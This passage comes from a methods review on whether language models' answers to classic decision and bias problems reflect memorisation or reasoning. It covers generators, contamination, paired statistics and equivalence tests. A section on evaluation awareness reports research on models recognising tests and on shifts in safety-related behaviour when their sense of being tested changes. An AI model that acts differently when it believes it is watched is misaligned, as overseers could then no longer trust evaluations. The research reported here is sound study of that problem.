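Using invented words is a more drastic way to make problems new. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used them to test whether models revise their answers when new information requires it. A conversation might state that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then ask whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The correct answer is yes until a later message says that the Zibber is an exception.

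The program builds a network of such rules and exceptions. It then gives the items pronounceable nonsense names, turns each link into a sentence and computes the right answer after every message. The main set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions.

Sadhu and colleagues argue that a model can answer these questions correctly only by reasoning about the stated facts. That is a little too strong. Its training data can't have included anything about Zibbers, but it could still guess between "yes", "no" and "unknown", or respond to the word "exception" without following the rules.

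They also repeated part of the test with 20 different seeds, and the scores hardly changed. A lucky draw is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but every draw used the same templates, and templates can affect the results a lot. In one part of the test, each message came with two questions, one asking for the answer and the other asking whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the case for it. The researchers measured how much more accurate a model was when new facts supported its answer than when they contradicted it. For one Gemma model, this gap was −0.007 with the questions in the usual order and 0.259 with the order reversed.

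Nonsense company names would do no harm in an Allais pair, because the problem's structure depends on the numbers. But a generator for conjunction problems has to use real occupations and hobbies, as in the synthetic Linda problems of *A Peek into Token Bias*. The description in these problems must make the added detail seem likely, and people have no stereotypes about made-up occupations or hobbies.

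### Thousands of random gambles

Psychologists also generate choice problems by program to study people. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, sampled about 100,000 pairs of gambles. They excluded duplicates, problems from earlier studies and pairs of identical gambles. They then drew 13,006 of these problems at random and collected 242,879 choices from online workers to create the choices13k dataset.

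A model can match the one or two figures on human choices from a famous problem by memory or by luck, but a dataset like choices13k provides thousands of such figures, and hardly anyone has written about its individual problems. Researchers can use it to see whether a model's choices change as people's do when a prize becomes more likely or a small loss appears. The approach also works for games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 90,000 human decisions in more than 2,400 generated two-player games.

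With this much data, researchers can also compare whole theories. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared several on 9,831 problems in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Expected utility theory, with the utility curve that best fit the data, correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred in 81.4 percent of problems. Prospect theory, which also allows for people giving some probabilities too much weight, reached 82.3 percent. A neural network that could use any pattern in the two gambles reached 84.8 percent.

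Prospect theory uses this uneven weighting to explain the Allais problem, but on random gambles the weighting improved the predictions by less than one percentage point. Peterson and colleagues also found that people overweighted small probabilities much less than classic studies suggest, partly because the new problems covered a wider range. So a model could match people closely on thousands of random gambles and still choose quite differently from them on an Allais pair.

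Collecting the data online may also have weakened the effects. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k with data from laboratory experiments. Even when one gamble was clearly better, the online workers' choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory data would predict. A model explained more than half of the difference between the datasets by assuming that some people guessed and the rest chose less reliably. A language model that always takes the clearly better gamble may therefore look less human when compared with choices13k than when compared with laboratory data.

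Random gambles also make it hard to test for Allais-type reversals, which appear only across a linked pair of choices. A program drew each problem in choices13k separately, so linked pairs would occur only by chance.

The researchers behind the prediction competitions that inspired choices13k dealt with this by combining random gambles with ones designed to produce the known departures from expected utility theory. According to *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025), the gambles in the 2015 competition covered 14 such phenomena, including the Allais paradox. A test of language models could do the same, using generated Allais pairs to look for the reversal and random gambles to see how the model chooses in general.

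### When the generator becomes training data

Publishing a generator lets others check it, but its problems can then enter the training data of later models. Malberg and colleagues released their tests and code and asked people not to train models on the tests. That request can't stop web crawlers from collecting pages for training, and researchers make more copies when they reuse the material. Itzhak and colleagues used these tests for 30 of the 32 biases they studied. The pretrained models in that study had not been trained on the tests, but a model trained in 2026 may well have been.

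The same applies to choices13k, which anyone can download without registering. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, presents the choices13k gambles as plain text about two gambling machines. If that text and the human answers enter a training set, a model trained on it can learn them in almost the same form as the test.

Published templates and code pose a different problem from published answers. For each bias, Malberg and colleagues built 1,000 tests from the same two templates. A model trained on many of these tests could learn to respond to their form, regardless of the company or the numbers. With the code, a developer could also train a model on a million new Allais pairs. The model might learn to choose consistently on every new pair from that generator but still reverse its preference when the same gambles appear in a different format.

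Developers can overfit to a test without training on it. Bourgin and colleagues warn that published test sets often become unofficial validation sets, meaning that people keep adjusting their models until the scores improve.

The simplest precaution is to publish the program but keep the seed secret, so others can inspect the method but can't reproduce the exact problems. The seed has to be a long random number, because anyone can quickly try all 10,000 four-digit seeds. Before the test, the researcher can also publish a cryptographic hash of the seed, a code that is easy to compute from the seed but practically impossible to reverse. If the hash covers only one seed, revealing that seed later proves that the researcher didn't try many seeds and keep the one with the best results.

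A private seed gives little protection if the program has few possible outputs. Anyone with the Allais generator could list all 61 combinations of probabilities and every story in it. The researcher should therefore keep some of the stories and templates private too.

If each new model is tested on problems generated from a new seed, it can't have seen those exact texts. It can also be tested on the published problems to check for leaks. If it does much better on those than on new problems from the same program, it has probably learned some of the published ones. Sets from different seeds vary a little in difficulty, so this comparison needs many problems and several seeds.

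Researchers can also wait to release the problems until they have finished testing. In the meantime, they can give reviewers private access and publish a few examples that aren't in the test. But testing a commercial model means sending the problems to the company that runs it, and the company may keep them, so even an unpublished set is no longer fully private.

These precautions protect the wording and the numbers, but every pair from this generator has the structure of the Allais problem, so a model can still apply the paradigm script. One way to detect this is to generate additional pairs in which people don't usually switch, such as pairs with the same probabilities but payments of only a few euros. If people gamble both times on those pairs and a model takes the sure payment first and the gamble second, the model may be applying the famous pattern without weighing the amounts.

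## Comparing results on old and new versions

A model's answers to an old problem and a new one will usually differ a little, so a researcher has to work out how much of the difference could be due to chance. The calculation depends on the problem, because each answer to the Linda problem is right or wrong, while the Asian disease and Allais problems require comparing two sets of choices for each version.

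### Problems with a right answer

Suppose a model answers 200 conjunction problems, each in an old and a new version, with these invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 140 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 20 |

The model got 85 percent of the old versions right and 75 percent of the new ones. In 160 of the pairs it did equally well on both versions, so only the other 40 can show whether the rewriting mattered. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of pairs in which only the old version was right, and $n_{21}$ the number in which only the new version was right. If the rewriting made no difference, each of the 40 pairs would be equally likely to fall into either group, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

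$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21} + n_{12}}} = \frac{10 - 30}{\sqrt{40}} = -3.16.$$

The minus sign means the model did better on the old versions. A fair coin would produce a z this far from zero, in either direction, about once in 600 tries.

The formula is an approximation, and *A Peek into Token Bias*, which applies the test to conjunction problems, recommends it only when more than ten pairs differ. With ten or fewer, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. If five pairs favor the old version and one favors the new, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22 percent of the time.

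Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 10-point drop in accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points when we analyze the pairs, but about 8 when we treat the old and new versions as separate samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

McNemar's test requires results that are actually paired. If a researcher runs the Linda problem 200 times and the restaurant problem 200 times, the 17th run of one has no connection to the 17th run of the other. That experiment has only one pair of problems, so the test doesn't apply to its runs.

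*A Peek into Token Bias* treats an even split as what a genuine reasoner would produce. A reasoner probably would produce one if the two versions were equally difficult, but so would a model that guesses every answer, so an even split is not evidence of reasoning. An uneven split is still evidence that the rewriting mattered.

### The contamination gap in a framing problem

For a framing problem, the contamination gap is a difference between two differences. Write G for the share choosing the sure option under the gain wording, and L for the share choosing it under the loss wording:

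$$\text{gap} = (G_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{old}}) - (G_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{new}}).$$

Here is another invented example, with 200 runs for each of the four combinations:

| Version | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| New | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

The gap is 50 − 15 = 35 points. All four percentages contain some chance variation, and these errors add up. For a share p measured in n runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the gap is

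$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} = 0.058.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the interval runs from 24 to 46. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

The same formula works for an Allais pair if the model makes each choice in a separate run. G is then the share of runs in which it picks Option A in the first choice, and L is the share in which it picks Option A in the second.

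The effect can also be smaller on the old version than on the new one. A model trained on many warnings about framing might avoid the framing effect on the famous problem but still show it on an unfamiliar one.

### Why many stories are better than many runs

The margin of 11 points applies only to this model's behavior on these exact prompts. The calculation is valid for that purpose if each run starts in a fresh session, because the runs are then separate draws from the model's possible answers. But 200 runs of one model are not like 200 people, who differ in what they have read, how they feel about risk and how they understand the question. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for analyzing individual responses as if they came from independent participants.

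Most researchers also want to know how the model behaves on new stories in general, and one story is a sample of one. Suppose the framing effect varies across new stories with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each row below except the last uses the same number of runs:

| New versions tested | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 story, 200 runs per wording | ±41 points |
| 40 stories, 5 runs per wording for each | ±13 points |
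| 1 story, unlimited runs | ±40 points |

If the researcher tests only one new story, the 35-point gap could easily be due to something peculiar to that story. Running it more times barely helps, because that reduces only the noise in the answers to that story. The canonical version doesn't need multiple variants, since the researcher wants to know about that particular text.

A researcher can calculate the margin from real data with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 40 stories at random from the 40 in the test, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the runs that belong to each. It then recalculates the gap, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. The software for comparing test results described in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way because treating repeated answers as independent makes the error look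 too small. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller's standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping. However, a researcher who has tested only three stories cannot learn much about stories in general with any method.

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove noise, because this can distort the result. For example, if a model normally picks the sure option 55 percent of the time under the gain wording and 45 percent under the loss wording, at temperature zero it would always pick the sure option under the gain wording and never under the loss wording. A 10-point framing effect would become a 100-point one. If the model answers immediately and its probabilities are available, a researcher can avoid run-to-run noise by reading off the 55 and 45 percent directly.

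Because runs cost little, researchers can also test many prompts and models until a result looks interesting. If 20 models all treat old and new versions alike, about one will still show a significant difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Lin recommends choosing the main comparison in advance and reporting every variant, including abandoned ones.

### Supporting a claim of "no difference"

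When a test finds no significant difference between two versions, the difference may be negligible, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Researchers often overlook the second possibility and conclude that the versions don't differ. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain this mistake in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* and recommend an equivalence test to tell the two cases apart.

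The researcher first decides which differences would be too small to matter, say anything under 10 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap of +10 or more and a gap of −10 or less. If d is the observed gap, SE its standard error and Δ the chosen limit, the data must satisfy both

$$\frac{d + \Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d - \Delta}{SE} < -1.645.$$

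This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the gap to lie entirely between −10 and +10.

Suppose another model takes the sure option 85 and 50 percent of the time on the canonical version, a difference of 35 points, and 84 and 52 percent on the new one, a difference of 32. The gap between versions is 3 points. With 200 runs per cell, its 90% interval runs from about −7 to 13. The interval includes zero, so the gap isn't significant, but it also includes gaps above 10 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 800 runs per cell, the interval would run from about −2 to 8, and the researcher could say that any gap on these two texts is smaller than 10 points. A claim about new stories in general would again require testing many stories.

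A gap can also be statistically significant but still negligible. With enough runs, a 2-point gap will differ reliably from zero even though it falls well within the limits.

The conclusion depends heavily on the limits. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* calls four versions of a test parallel because response times differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations, but that limit allows a sizeable difference. In the framing case, 10 points would be small next to the original 50-point effect, but it is almost half of the 22-point average across similar problems. Tighter limits require larger samples. According to Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, an experiment that compares two groups needs 429 observations in each to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out differences of 0.2 standard deviations, if there is no true difference. For 0.1 standard deviations,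 it needs 1,713 in each.

### What different explanations predict

A reliable gap between results on the old and new versions shows that the wording or story affected the model's answers, but not why. The table gives the framing effect we would expect if each explanation were the only one that applied. The last column gives the expected effect when the prompt tells the model it is taking part in a study of framing effects.

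| Explanation | Canonical version | Paraphrase | New cover story | Experiment named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall of the typical human answers | Large, perhaps near the published 50 points | Smaller as more of the wording changes | Little or none | Little change on a new story |
| Paradigm script | Large | Large | Present if the model recognizes the type of experiment | Larger, especially on a new story |
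| General human-like tendency | Present | About the same | Present, but varies with the story as it does in people | Little change |
| Reasoning that the two wordings are equivalent | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

A model may have a weak general tendency to show an effect and also remember the famous problem. The effect would then be large on the canonical version, where memory strengthens it, and smaller on other versions.

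The pattern is different for a conjunction problem, because the remembered answer is probably the correct one. Recall, a paradigm script and reasoning would then all lead to "bank teller" on the canonical version. On a new cover story, recall no longer helps, but the script and reasoning still lead to the correct answer.

One way to distinguish the script from reasoning is to write a question that only looks like a conjunction problem. An example is whether the harbor restaurant with the nets on its ceiling is more likely to have a nightclub in its basement or to sell its own smoked fish. Neither possibility includes the other, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply and the smoked fish is the better answer. A model that has learned to reject whatever fits the description will choose the nightclub.

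### Crossing the content with the label

If a model shows a framing effect on a new story when the prompt doesn't name the experiment, the effect could come from either a paradigm script or a general human-like tendency. To separate the two, a researcher can test both old and new content, with prompts that do and don't name the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses this design for five classic psychological effects. A framing problem needs eight prompts, because each of the four combinations has a gain and a loss wording.

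Comparing the old and new stories without naming the experiment measures the ordinary contamination gap. Comparing the new story with and without the name measures how much the name adds when the model can't recall the text. If the framing effect on the new story is 10 points without the name and 45 points with it, the model can produce the famous pattern on new material but mostly doesn't unless the prompt names the experiment. That would suggest the model is repeating a learned result more than showing a general tendency. If the effect is about 25 points in all four combinations of story and naming, a general tendency is more plausible, though the model may also have recognized the experiment without being given its name.

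A label can influence even a model that knows nothing about the research. Someone told that a study is about conformity may guess that they should conform. A deliberately wrong label helps check for this. Bose proposes such a test but has not run it.

For the nursery problem, one prompt could correctly describe a study of framing effects, another could wrongly describe a study of risk aversion, and a third could mention only "a study". If the framing effect grows under the correct label, but the model takes the sure option in both wordings under the wrong one, the model is following the label. If the effect grows equally under all three, mentioning any study is enough to increase it. If no label changes the model's answers, the model either has a general tendency to show the effect or recognizes the problem from its text.

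### Other reasons for a gap

Models might score lower on a new version because it is harder. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave six models 100 questions from the MMLU exam in their original form, in a paraphrase, and in a version that described key names and things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions. They assume that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop. But even that model would have an extra step in the indirect version, because it would first have to work out what the description refers to.

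GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its accuracy was higher on them (67.7 percent) than on the original questions (58.8 percent). The model may do better on its own wording, but the difference could also be due to chance. With 100 questions, the change in a single model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 points if we treat the two versions as separate samples.

Another way to check whether the new test is harder is to compare models. *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's score gap between two tests with the gaps of reference models. If every model scores 10 points lower on the new test, a 10-point drop is no reason to suspect one of them of contamination. This works less well for the Linda problem because the reference models were very probably trained on it too, so a gap they all share could come from memorization. People who don't know the problem are a better comparison in that case.

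The new version might also be less clear than the original. To check, a researcher can ask the model in a separate session how many trees will die under Method 1. If the model makes more mistakes on this question than on the matching one about the Asian disease problem, the researcher needs to rewrite the new version before interpreting the gap in results.

The results may also differ because a story about trees matters less than one about human lives. That could happen without any memory of the experiment, since people might care less about trees too. Another version, about 840 passengers on a sinking ferry, would change the story but keep human lives at stake. If the gap is just as large with the ferry, the lower value of trees is a poor explanation for it.

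Even a clear and serious story can lead a model to assume different background facts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model was given a product priced at $8 instead of $5. The model assumed that competitors' prices and other conditions had also changed, and its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. Similarly, a model might assume that the nursery has insurance, which would make the gamble less risky. The researcher could state that it has none, but that draws attention to the financial loss and may change the choice in another way. Using many stories is safer because it keeps any single assumption from driving the result.

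### When the model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness means treating a prompt as a test or experiment and answering accordingly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use, based on the internal activity of each of six models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that the difference affects their answers.

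The evidence is mixed on whether models act on a sense that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted its safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the shift varied across models. It also cites a study of openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. Neither result is much evidence about how models choose between gambles.

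A vignette about 600 lives and two lettered programs and one about 840 apple trees both look like tests, even to a model that has seen neither. If the model recognizes both as tests and reacts in the same way, the reaction largely cancels out of the contamination gap, though both framing effects could still differ from those the model would show if a real nursery owner asked for advice. If the model recognizes only the famous version as a test, its reaction becomes part of the gap. That gap would still come from having read about the experiment, even if the model never recalled an answer.

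When a model's reasoning is visible, a researcher can look for signs that the model recognizes a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scoring guide that counts remarks such as "this might be a test". But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so it also helps to present the same choice as an ordinary request, such as an email from the nursery owner. Both old and new content should appear in this form, because the email format may change the answers for other reasons.

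### Why a zero gap does not prove reasoning

Several patterns of behavior can make the gap between the old and new versions close to zero and pass an equivalence test. A model that takes the sure option 97 percent of the time in every condition would produce this result, since both framing effects would be zero. So would a model whose general tendency produces a 25-point effect on both versions, or one that applies the same script to both. Two influences can also cancel out, for example if memory adds 15 points to the effect on the old problem and the new story adds 15 points to its own effect for other reasons.

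The size of each effect rules out some of these possibilities. If both framing effects are 25 points, the model isn't treating the two wordings as equivalent. If both are zero, the model may be weighing the options or following a fixed habit, and we can find out which by changing something that ought to affect the choice.

In the nursery problem, Method 1 saves 210 of the 840 trees. If we raise Method 2's chance of saving all 840 from 1/4 to 3/4, it saves 630 on average, and most people who care how many trees survive should prefer it. If we lower the chance to 1/20, it saves only 42 on average, and Method 1 is clearly more attractive. A model that always takes the sure option will choose Method 1 in both cases, and one that applies the framing script will keep switching when the wording changes. A model that chooses Method 2 at 3/4 and Method 1 at 1/20, under both wordings, is at least responding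 to the odds.

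## Evidence from the Linda problem

All four of Bini and colleagues' benchmark models solved the original Linda problem every time, so it is now too easy to be much use as a test. Researchers need conjunction problems that are absent from every model's training data to find out whether this success extends beyond the original text.

*A Peek into Token Bias*, by Bowen Jiang and colleagues, started this line of research. They say a model has a token bias if changing words that don't affect a problem's logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, all since replaced by newer ones.

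### Synthetic problems from stories, diseases and celebrities

Jiang and colleagues made six kinds of conjunction problem and generated 100 of each:

- For one kind, GPT-4 wrote a short biography of an invented person, using the description of Linda as a model, and added a hobby to match. A random occupation came from US labor statistics.
- Three kinds started from everyday stories and news reports. The last sentence of the story became the first option. The second option repeated it, added "to", "because" or "so that", and let GPT-4 complete the sentence.
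- The disease problems described a patient and asked whether one symptom was more likely than that symptom together with another.
- The celebrity problems paired an unlikely event with a very likely one. For example, is it more likely that the first show of Taylor Swift's 2027 tour flops, or that it flops but she eventually sells over a million tickets?

The story problems are less like the Linda problem than they seem. In one of them, Michelle is very hungry and finds nothing in her refrigerator. The first option is that she would likely buy food at the grocery store, and the second might add "because she found nothing to eat at home". The reader already knows that, so the first option, which is correct under the conjunction rule, is only slightly more probable than the second. Jiang and colleagues didn't report how people answer these problems, so we don't know how tempting people find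 the wrong answers.

They asked the models each question in six ways, using zero, one or three worked examples, each with and without an instruction to think step by step.

### When the added detail stops fitting

The first test compared two versions of each problem. Kai, for instance, is a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who cares about preserving his cultural heritage. Is he more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also participates in cultural preservation organizations? That added detail is the lure, because it fits the description and makes the conjunction tempting. The other version replaces it with a supposedly irrelevant detail, that he is learning to play the ukulele. (The ukulele comes from Hawaii, so this detail may fit Kai better than the researchers intended.)

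The table counts the pairs, out of 400, in which a model got only one of the two versions right. In the first two columns of numbers, the models answered directly, without examples.

| Model | Right only with the lure | Right only without it | Right only without it, after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 160 | 132 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 | 357 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 360 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 215 | 115 |
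| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 272 | 77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 321 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 | 364 | 175 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17 | 241 | 140 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 388 | 74 |

Removing the lure helped every model, and the difference was statistically significant in 51 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt. This shows that details that fit the description mislead models, much as they mislead people. But both versions of the problem were new, so this test can't measure how much a model gained from having the Linda problem in its training data.

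The counts allow a rough comparison with the original problem. Claude 3 Opus got at least 241 of the 400 tempting problems wrong, so its accuracy on them was at most 40 percent. Llama 3 70B's accuracy was at most 20 percent. Yet neither model ever missed the original problem in Bini and colleagues' study. The difference is large and in the direction we would expect if the models had memorized the famous answer. However, the two studies used different prompts, and some of the difference may come from the new problems themselves, since many have options that are almost equally probable.

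### From Linda to Bob

The best-known result in the paper by Jiang and colleagues comes from changing the name "Linda" to "Bob" in a worked example that came before the test question. The model saw either the Linda problem or a problem about Bob, each with its solution, and then answered the same new question about someone else.

The table gives the results for 500 questions. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when Bob replaced Linda.

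| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob | Loss, answering directly | Loss, thinking step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 164 | 18 | 29 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | −1 | 8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62 | 48 | 3 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 241 | 33 | 42 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | 47 | 46 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 162 | 9 | 31 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | 17 | 16 |
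| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | 54 | 48 |

Sixteen of the 18 losses are statistically significant. The exceptions are GPT-4o and Llama 2 70B when they answered directly, although Jiang and colleagues describe a consistent drop in all the models.

Verbatim recall of "bank teller" can't explain these results, because that answer isn't an option in a question about Michelle's groceries. If the famous example helped, it probably made the model more likely to treat the next question as a conjunction problem. The model might then have applied the conjunction rule, or it might only have followed a learned pattern that the tempting answer to this kind of problem is wrong.

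But the two examples differ in much more than the name. Bob is 29, studied environmental science, and spends his weekends cleaning up parks. The options are that he works for a renewable energy company, or that he works for one and belongs to an environmental advocacy group. The first option fits Bob well, whereas "bank teller" fits Linda badly. The wording also changes from "more probable" to "more possible".

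The order of the options also differs, which could matter more. The correct answer comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. According to the paper's appendix, 400 of the 500 test questions were story or celebrity problems, and the templates for those put the correct answer first. Unless the researchers shuffled the options before the test, a model that copied the position of the answer in the example would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example. This could produce much of the reported effect even if the model recognized neither name.

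The researchers could settle this by changing one thing at a time, first changing only Linda's name in the example, then keeping her name and reversing the options. They ran a cleaner test like this on another famous puzzle, which asks for the smallest number of races needed to find the fastest of 25 horses. Replacing only the horses with other animals significantly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and Claude. They did not report a similar comparison for the original Linda question.

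### Famous names and open hints

A third test replaced a celebrity's name in a question with an ordinary one, changing Taylor Swift to Lauren. Jiang and colleagues write that they rejected every null hypothesis in this test, which would mean that the change made a significant difference in every case, but their table shows a significant difference in only 19 of 54 cases.

The effect was clearest when the prompt contained no worked examples, with 13 of 18 comparisons significant. Claude 3 Sonnet, answering directly, solved 33 of the 100 problems only when they used the ordinary name and 4 only when they used the celebrity's. With one or three examples in the prompt, 6 of 36 comparisons were significant.

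Jiang and colleagues treat the name as irrelevant, which is correct under the conjunction rule. But Taylor Swift is far more likely than an unknown Lauren to sell a million tickets, so changing the name weakens the lure, as replacing Kai's cultural organizations did. A model could do better on the Lauren version without having memorized any conjunction problem about Taylor Swift.

The researchers also gave the models hints. A weak hint identified the question as "a Linda Problem" about the conjunction fallacy. A strong hint explained the rule and included an instruction to "consistently choose the option involving a single event". Both kinds improved the results. The strong hint gives away the answer, so a model can succeed by following instructions. The weak hint is more informative, because a model that answers a new question correctly only when the prompt names the fallacy has learned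 something relevant but doesn't use it without the hint.

### Inconsistent reasoning or none at all

The paper's full title ends with the claim that large language models are "not yet genuine reasoners". Jiang and colleagues assume that, apart from random slips, a genuine reasoner reaches the same conclusion however a problem is worded. Both the models and people fail to meet that standard. Tversky and Kahneman's students also did better or worse depending on the wording, and it would be odd to conclude that they couldn't reason.

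Sensitivity to a name or a detail shows that a model relies partly on surface cues, not that it relies on them alone. GPT-4o, for example, got at least 90 percent of the tempting problems wrong when it answered directly, but it was almost perfect after three worked examples, even though every test problem was new. Jiang and colleagues reply that its failures in the other conditions are enough to support their conclusion. Those failures show that GPT-4o didn't apply the rule reliably, but they leave open whether it could do so at all.

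The model's success after the examples doesn't prove that it was reasoning either. The correct option in these problems is always the shorter one, and a model could learn to choose the shorter option from three examples. To rule this out, the test would need questions that only look like conjunction problems and whose correct answer is the longer option.

The paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. In 2024, models that could explain the conjunction fallacy often failed to avoid it in a new story, and small changes to the prompt changed the results considerably. This is a good reason not to treat a correct answer to the Linda problem as evidence of a general skill.

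### A woman reading in a café

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, had planned to give the Linda problem to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In early trials, ChatGPT consistently committed the fallacy. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. This led the group to drop the problem.

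The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have been responsible. They have no direct evidence and give no counts for the trials before or after the post, so the timing could be a coincidence. But if a developer did correct the answer, ChatGPT could have improved on this one famous question without getting better at conjunction problems in general.

They wrote the problem about the woman reading in a café to replace it. ChatGPT chose "an artist who likes to read" in 18 of 20 sessions and "an artist" in one, and gave no answer in the other. Among 20 people, 10 chose the conjunction. If ChatGPT and people were equally likely to choose it, a difference this large would occur about once in 70 tries. (The paper appears to have swapped the confidence intervals for the two groups.)

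The explanations differed too. All ten people who chose "an artist" pointed out that the conjunction was less likely. The one time ChatGPT chose it, its only explanation was that a woman who is reading doesn't necessarily like to read.

The café problem removed the published text but kept a lure. ChatGPT's errors on it show that the model could commit the fallacy without having read an answer to that exact question. The researchers dropped the original problem, so they couldn't compare scores on the two versions to measure a contamination gap.

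A much smaller change had a different result in an informal exchange reported in *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023). The researchers changed only Linda's name, to "Marta", and her age, to 33. ChatGPT answered correctly and, when asked, explained the problem with textbook accuracy. The researchers wondered whether it was reasoning or had learned from people that the intuitive answer is wrong here, and they said this wasn't a serious test. ChatGPT could easily have recognized the problem, since nearly all of the original wording was still there.

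### Replacing the lure with codes

Chadimová and colleagues gave the café problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 70B, 20 times each. None of the 80 responses was correct, but 19 of the 20 Gemini responses were refusals to choose, so this result makes the models look slightly worse than they were.

In the versions with meaningless codes, the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". One coded version also described in neutral terms what each code stood for, such as "a property describing their hair". The results, out of 10 runs per model, were very uneven:

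| Model | Correct, codes with descriptions | Correct, codes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 |

The totals are similar, at 13 and 14 out of 40, but most of the correct answers come from GPT-4 in one version and from Gemini in the other. So it isn't clear that the codes have a general effect on models. When Gemini got a coded version wrong, its explanation was that the extra code made the option more specific and therefore more likely. This is an error about probability that doesn't depend on any stereotype about artists.

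A second experiment presented the woman's details as a table and used five newer models. They gave 11 correct answers out of 50 with ordinary words and 32 with codes. When the researchers added two lines to the coded version saying that the occupation might be linked to her hair and the hobby to her activity, the number of correct answers fell to 14. Both coded versions used the same codes, so neither contained more of the original wording for a model to recognize. The added lines partly restored the lure, which is the most likely reason for the fall.

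These experiments therefore mainly test the effect of the lure. They can't show how much a model benefits from having the Linda problem in its training data, because the café problem had already replaced it.

### Reasoning models and an edited Linda

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, did better on the café problem. In the same study, Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking got it right in all 10 runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 6 out of 10. When the details came as a table, Gemini again got all 10 right, but o3-mini got only 3.

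However, Suri and colleagues had put the café problem and an explanation of the correct answer online in 2023, before either reasoning model came out. The models may have reasoned their way to the answer, but their training data could also have contained text about the problem.

Jiang and colleagues changed the story and kept the logic. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) cite that work but keep most of the story and make the answer obvious. In their version of the Linda problem, the description ends by stating that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement, and the second is correct because the description states it.

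OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still chose "bank teller". It identified the question as a version of the Linda problem, listed the two options from the classic form, and explained why a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, although the question contained no conjunction. This is the clearest sign of recall in any of these studies, because the original answer was wrong here and nothing in the new text supported it. But it is a single reply, which the researchers chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often o1 makes this mistake.

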